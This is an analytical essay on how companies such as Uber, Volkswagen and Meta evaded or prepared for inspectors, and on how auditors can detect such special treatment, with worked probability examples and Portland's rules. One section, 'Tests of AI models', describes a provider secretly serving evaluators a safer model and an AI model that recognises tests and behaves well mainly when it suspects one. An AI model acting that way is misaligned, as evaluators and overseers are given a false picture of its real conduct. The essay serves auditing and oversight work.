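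Uber chose that location to avoid the particular examiners who worked there. But a geofence depends on where a phone is, so a visitor inside the boundary would have received the same disguised app as a reviewer, while a reviewer working elsewhere would have received the ordinary one. In the notation above, Uber used the location, c, as a proxy for the person, u. I would therefore call this test recognition by mechanism and inspector recognition by purpose. The same is true of the geofences Uber's staff proposed for Danish police stations.

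The mechanism matters more to an examiner. Apple's reviewers did not need false names, because they could examine the app from another place. According to the Times, Apple engineers outside the headquarters discovered what Uber was doing. For reviewers inside, the app worked and only the forbidden part was hidden, which was closer to a false pass than to Greyball's refusals.

Uber told reporters that it used fingerprinting to prevent fraud, for example in China, where drivers had earned bonuses by requesting rides from bogus accounts on stolen phones. It denied tracking individual users or their locations after they deleted the app, as Lui (2017) reports in *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*. Preventing fraud may be a good reason to fingerprint phones, but it does not explain why Uber hid the practice from Apple. Apple could also impose a much stronger penalty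 than Portland could. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly told Kalanick to stop if he wanted Uber's app to remain in the App Store, and Kalanick agreed.

### Meta and the searches regulators were likely to make

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a harder case because it did remove some of what regulators were looking for. In 2024, Japanese regulators were concerned about scam ads on both platforms and checked Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, according to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025). Meta estimated that doing this everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

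Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Before long they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then built lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

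This resembled test recognition in that Meta worked out what the test would be and prepared for it. It was not inspector recognition, because an ordinary user who typed the same words would have seen the same results as a regulator. But Volkswagen's cars went back to polluting when the test ended, while the ads Meta deleted stayed deleted. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, relied on this point, saying that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform.

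Stone is right that the deletions did some good, but they were likely to mislead regulators about how many scam ads remained. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 500. If the company deletes only those 500, the same searches will find none, even though the total has fallen by only 5 percent. The searches were a useful sample only as long as Meta treated the ads they found like all the others.

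Meta went further by making its systems recheck every ad that turned up in a new library search, a second screening that other ads might not get. This also removed real scams, but it made the library a less reliable guide to the rest of the platform.

Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half over the past year. If that figure is sound, it is better evidence of improvement than the library searches, because users report the ads they come across. I think the Japanese effort is most fairly described as preparing for the test. It was less deceptive than Volkswagen's software, but it could still give regulators a false picture. To correct it, they would have needed different searches or a random sample of ads.

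### Tests of AI models

An outside evaluator of an AI model often works much like the auditors Le Merrer and colleagues describe, sending the model questions or tasks and studying its answers. If the provider knows which account belongs to the evaluator and secretly serves that account a more careful model than its customers get, it is recognizing the inspector. As with Greyball, the decision is made on the company's servers, but the result is a false pass rather than a refusal of service. A provider might also treat an evaluator differently without deceiving it, for example by openly supplying a version without the usual safeguards so that the evaluator can study the underlying model. The evaluator then knows that its results do not describe what customers receive.

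If an AI model behaves differently because something in the task suggests a test, it is recognizing the test. Using a different account would not help the evaluator, but a more realistic task might. This behavior can arise without anyone at the company designing it. Someone had to choose the time and distance limits in Volkswagen's software, but an AI model acquires much of its behavior through training. If training rewards good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests, the model might learn to behave well in those situations and less reliably elsewhere. There might then be no separate block of code or email from a worried engineer for an examiner to find.

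For that reason, the emissions rule seems a better starting point for AI than a ban on deliberate cheating. Regulators could ask whether a model's safeguards work less well in ordinary use than in testing, and require the developer to explain any difference, even an unintended one. Their job would be harder than the EPA's, because people use AI models for so many purposes that it would be difficult to agree on what counts as normal use. A car has only a few regulated pollutants and a fairly familiar range of driving conditions.

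## How an examiner can detect special treatment

A company that recognizes every request from an auditor can give the auditor one set of answers and its customers another. The auditor then learns only how the company treats auditors, even after asking more questions of the same kind. This limits any black-box audit, in which the auditor sees a system's answers but not its code or records.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that a platform can pass a fairness audit with false answers when the regulator sends its questions through an interface the platform has set up for audits. The regulator might, for example, be checking whether the platform approves women nearly as often as men. The platform knows which questions it will have to answer and how the regulator will score them, so if its real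 answers would fail, it can look for a different set that would pass and send that instead. This is impossible only if no set of answers would pass, and then an honest platform would fail too.

The proof assumes that the platform recognizes every question and that the regulator has nothing else to compare the answers with. Uber was in a weaker position than this in Portland, where officers got at least eight cars in the first ten days. An examiner can try to remove either advantage, but each method has a drawback.

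### Accounts the company does not recognize

The most direct method is to order rides through accounts that the company has no reason to suspect. Portland's officers apparently had to use their real names in 2014. The city could have sent mystery shoppers instead, as Brussels did the next month, but Uber blocked all newly registered users in Brussels.

An inspector's account has to look ordinary well before the inspector needs it, with a history of real rides and a payment card that has no link to the city. It may work for only one inspection, because the company can use the resulting ticket to identify which trip was a sting. Drivers can also learn to recognize an inspector, as the Portland City Auditor pointed out, so a city has to keep replacing inspectors as well as accounts.

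### A second source of answers

An auditor who cannot hide their identity can compare the answers from the audit interface with those from another source. Researchers did this with TikTok during the 2024 European elections and found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official interface and the data on its public site.

Two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore check whether there are more mismatches than honest error would produce. They tested this on a model that predicted high incomes for women only 24 percent as often as for men, when the fairness rule required at least 80 percent. A simulated platform could appear to comply by changing 32 percent of the negative answers about women to positive ones. The auditor had 750 queries and matched the two sources partly by guessing people's sex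 from their first names, which was right 94.2 percent of the time. Using 127 queries for cross-checks gave a 70 percent chance of catching the platform, and using about 340 made detection practically certain. More cross-checks leave fewer queries for measuring fairness, so the auditor's estimate of how unfair the platform is becomes less precise.

The auditor must also work out, without the company's help, how often the two sources disagree when the company answers honestly. Otherwise, a company that planned to falsify a tenth of its answers could claim that the sources normally disagree about that often, and the auditor would excuse the mismatches.

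The second source must be one the company does not adjust for the auditor. The researchers suggest using the platform's public interface and disguising the auditor's internet address and behavior. But Uber used Greyball to falsify the public app itself. Portland's airport inspections avoided this problem because they bypassed the app.

### Knowing what honest answers look like

An auditor may already know how an honest company would answer some questions. For example, a fair moderation system should allow a social media post that plainly breaks no rule. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied how much this knowledge helps in the worst case, when the platform can identify every audit question and sees them all before answering any.

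They showed that this knowledge is useless if the platform has it too, because the platform can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor therefore needs a private set of examples with known answers. That is awkward for a public regulator, since a company accused of cheating can reasonably ask to see the evidence, and the examples lose their value once the company has seen them. The researchers also assumed that an honest platform's answers would always fall within the range the auditor expected. If the auditor chose that range poorly, it could wrongly accuse an honest company.

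An examiner could detect special treatment in a ride-hailing app by comparing their own results with how often ordinary riders get a car at the same place and hour. Portland had no figure for ordinary riders in December 2014 because Uber had just arrived there.

### Questions the company cannot pick out

A regulator with enough legal power can show the company all the questions but hide which answers the regulator will read. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of cases. The company answers all of them and produces a kind of digital seal that lets the auditor detect any later change to an answer. The auditor then reads a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching entries from a database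 without revealing which ones.

Hiding which cases were selected for an audit matters because a company that knows them may need to change very few answers to conceal special treatment. In an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point.

To catch such changes, the auditor includes some check questions whose honest answers it has obtained independently, perhaps by using the company's public service. The probability of catching at least one altered answer is

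P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where

- P is the probability that the auditor detects the manipulation;
- k is the number of check questions;
- n is the number of questions in the audit;
- m is the number of answers the company has altered;
- q is the probability that the company cannot tell a given check question from the others.

The fraction m/n is the chance that the company has altered a given answer. Multiplying it by q accounts for check questions that the company spots and answers honestly. The expression in parentheses is the chance that one check question reveals nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k questions reveal nothing. In an audit with hidden selection, the company has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. N, the size of that set, therefore replaces n, and m counts the alterations in the whole set.

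One of the researchers' examples uses data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. A model trained on the data gave positive predictions at rates that differed by 16.4 percentage points between two racial groups, and the company wanted to hide half of that gap. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to alter 39 answers. With 50 check questions and q = 0.8,

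P = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)^50 ≈ 0.68.

With hidden selection from 2,778 cases, the researchers assumed that the company would alter 156 answers, which gives

P = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 156/2,778)^50 ≈ 0.90.

The improvement from 68 to 90 percent is probably too optimistic. Altering 156 answers removes the entire gap, but the company only has to get it below the limit of 8.2 points. The researchers' formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the company to pass with a chosen probability, but the company may need far fewer. In this example, the gap in a random half of the cases would typically be within about two points of the gap in the full set. By a rough calculation, a company that altered about 94 answers would still pass about 80 percent of the time, and the auditor would have about a 75 percent chance of catching it. Hiding the selection still helps, because a company that altered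 fewer answers would be more likely to fail the audit outright.

Small differences are still very hard to catch. In a test on hate-speech data with a gap of only 0.8 points, 50 check questions exposed the manipulation less than 3 percent of the time, even with hidden selection.

The method requires modest computing power. Fetching an entry from a one-gigabyte database took about an eighth of a second, though the company also has to answer many more cases than the auditor reads. A greater weakness is that the company knows which cases the auditor might read and can behave differently in others. The method suits decisions that a company can make in advance, such as scoring thousands of loan applications. It would not work for ordering a ride, because Uber has to know where to send the car.

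### Four cancellations in four bookings

Portland's officers had none of these methods in December 2014. They had only failed booking attempts, including four by a city specialist at a concert hall on the first evening, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT).

Four cancellations in a row were more suspicious if drivers rarely canceled on ordinary riders. If each booking had the same chance r of cancellation, independently of the others, the chance of four in a row would be r⁴.

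| Cancellation rate for ordinary riders | Chance of four in four |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 6 in 1 million |
| 30% | About 8 in 1,000 |
| 80% | About 41 in 100 |

At either of the two lower rates, four cancellations would be good grounds for suspicion. But nobody knew the ordinary cancellation rate, because Uber had opened in Portland only 15 minutes before the specialist began. Insurance Journal attributed that evening's difficulties to high demand, and a rate of 80 percent may not be absurd for the first half hour of a new service.

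The bookings were not independent either. The specialist made all four from the same place, in the same half hour and presumably with the same account. Whatever made one driver cancel, such as heavy traffic outside the hall, could easily have affected the next. Suppose that drivers cancel 90 percent of bookings on one evening in ten and 5 percent on the others. The average rate is 13.5 percent, so if the bookings were independent, the chance of four cancellations would be about 3 in 10,000. But a bad evening affects all four bookings, so the true chance is about 7 in 100, some 200 times higher.

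Even a very small probability would not show what caused the cancellations. The table gives the chance of four cancellations if Uber was treating the specialist like anyone else, not the chance that Uber was treating the specialist that way. Drivers could have canceled on their own because they recognized a city employee or disliked the trip. Uber later admitted that it had tagged officials' accounts that evening, which makes Greyball a likely explanation, but the city could not have inferred this from the four cancellations alone.

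The city could have learned more by sending a second person with an unrecognized account to the same spot. Suppose the two had requested the same trip four times each, in random order, and drivers had canceled four of the eight bookings. If the account made no difference, the chance that all four canceled bookings were the official's would be 1 in 70. Heavy demand would not explain that result well, because both people would have faced it. The city would still have needed Uber's records to find out whether the company or its drivers had singled out the official.

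### What company records can add

Examiners also have a more theoretical reason to want records. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that answers an audit honestly and then changes its model, keeping only the answers it has already given. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than choosing them at random. The researchers concluded that regulators should have more than black-box access.

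In Uber's case, the useful records would list every ride request, the account that made it, any tag on that account, and whether the company, driver or rider canceled. These records could show why a ride was refused, which outside tests cannot. But a city needs the legal power to demand them and the staff to read them, and Portland had to agree to keep Uber's records secret. The company also controls the records and could leave things out.

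An examiner can check for omissions with the same formula. Suppose a company deletes one in ten refusals from the log it gives the city, and the city's testers have kept notes on 30 refused requests. If the company cannot tell those 30 from the rest, the chance that at least one is missing from the log is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. But if the company recognizes the testers, it can keep their refusals in the log and delete only other people's, and the testers will find nothing missing. So even an examiner with access to records needs some accounts that the company does not recognize.

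### Rules against blocking officials

Portland's trial rules of April 2015 banned companies from blocking officials, and the city extended the ban when it renewed the trial that August. In its 2017 audit, PBOT recommended making clear that any attempt to deceive or evade officials would lead to fines or the suspension or revocation of a company's permit. It recommended the same penalties for discriminating against riders by race, sex or ZIP code. It also asked for more enforcement staff, technology to capture data in real time and better access to the companies' data.

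Portland's current city code, in *16.40.020 Chapter Applies to All Companies, Drivers, and Vehicles*, prohibits companies and drivers from denying enforcement staff access to an app or "altering the presentation of any information" to them. That wording covers ghost cars as well as refusals. Breaking the rule is a Class A violation, and a company can also lose its permit.

The second part of the ban covers blocking or altering information "for the purpose of thwarting" the city's enforcement. It seems broad enough to protect a volunteer who orders rides on the city's behalf. For the city's own enforcement staff, the rule appears to apply whatever the company's motive, so the city would not have to prove one. The code also applies to companies without permits, so a company that launched without one, as Uber did in 2014, could not claim that the rules did not cover it.

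The City of Portland's *16.40.240 TNC Operating Responsibilities and Prohibitions*, amended in July 2026, gives inspectors a standard they lacked in 2014. Companies must provide reasonably prompt service, and the city presumes that a wait of more than 30 minutes is unreasonable unless the company shows otherwise. This should make an outright refusal easier to challenge, but it does little about slower service for inspectors, which one agency told PBOT it suspected. Riders in Portland waited six minutes on average in 2018, so a company could make inspectors wait twice as long and still be well within the limit.

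Laws elsewhere vary in what they let an examiner see. Vermont enacted a ride-hailing law, *An act relating to transportation network companies* (H.10), in 2018. Under Vermont's *Records; inspection*, the state inspects a random sample of up to 25 drivers' records per company, no more than once a year. Random selection makes it harder for a company to prepare particular files. However, the inspection covers drivers' compliance, so it could find an unqualified driver but would not show which riders the company had refused.

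On March 7, 2017, four days after the New York Times article, the Washington State Senate adopted an amendment by Billig (2017) that would have suspended a company's permit for six months for any "deceptive, manipulative, or coordinated practice" used to evade authorities. The clause covered authorities in general, not just one city's staff. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Analysis ESSB 5620*, the bill still contained the clause when the House took it up, along with a power to review randomly chosen company records. The bill does not appear to have become law.

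A company that expects to escape notice has less reason to fear a penalty. A fixed suspension might deter a company more than a fine that it could treat as a business expense, but a suspension would not have made Greyball easier to discover.

### What Portland did with the trip data

Portland might already have been able to discover refusals, because companies had to give it data on their rides. During the city auditor's 2016 review, transportation officials said they trusted the companies' figures. Firstpost's *Uber used software to evade 16 government officials, finds Portland investigation* reports that when the city closed its Greyball case in September 2017, Commissioner Dan Saltzman said the city had ensured that no attempts to evade regulators or deny service would be allowed in future. The data the city was collecting did not justify that much confidence.

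The Portland City Auditor found that by February 2019, the Portland Bureau of Transportation had built a database and was regularly checking that a small sample of actual rides appeared in the companies' reports. This was an improvement, but checking completed rides can only reveal rides missing from the reports. To look for unreported refusals, the bureau would have had to check requests that had not led to a ride.

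The auditor's office also considered its recommendation on surprise inspections resolved in 2019. Its explanation described where inspectors worked and which risks they looked for, but not how they kept companies from recognizing their accounts.

A year later, the Portland City Auditor's *Transportation Bureau has implemented most audit recommendations for private for hire vehicles* (2020) listed five of the eight 2016 recommendations as resolved. PBOT now aimed to inspect a random sample of at least 30 percent of permitted drivers each year and to carry out 900 office checks. The three unresolved recommendations all concerned data. PBOT said its own analysis showed that companies served every part of the city and that average waits were short, but still nobody had studied disparities in depth since 2015.

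Averages are unlikely to reveal a program like Greyball. Ride-hailing companies and taxis provided about 12 million rides in Portland in 2018, so even 10,000 deliberate refusals would have been fewer than one per thousand rides. To find them, an examiner would have to look for accounts or places where the company or its drivers canceled unusually often.

Uber and Lyft had not given the city the figures it needed for that, although the code had required them since 2017 to report cancellations by companies and drivers separately from those by customers. The auditor's office had apparently missed this in 2019, when it wrote that all the ride-hailing companies were reporting data as required. PBOT asked Uber and Lyft for the missing figures in February 2020, almost three years after the Greyball audit.
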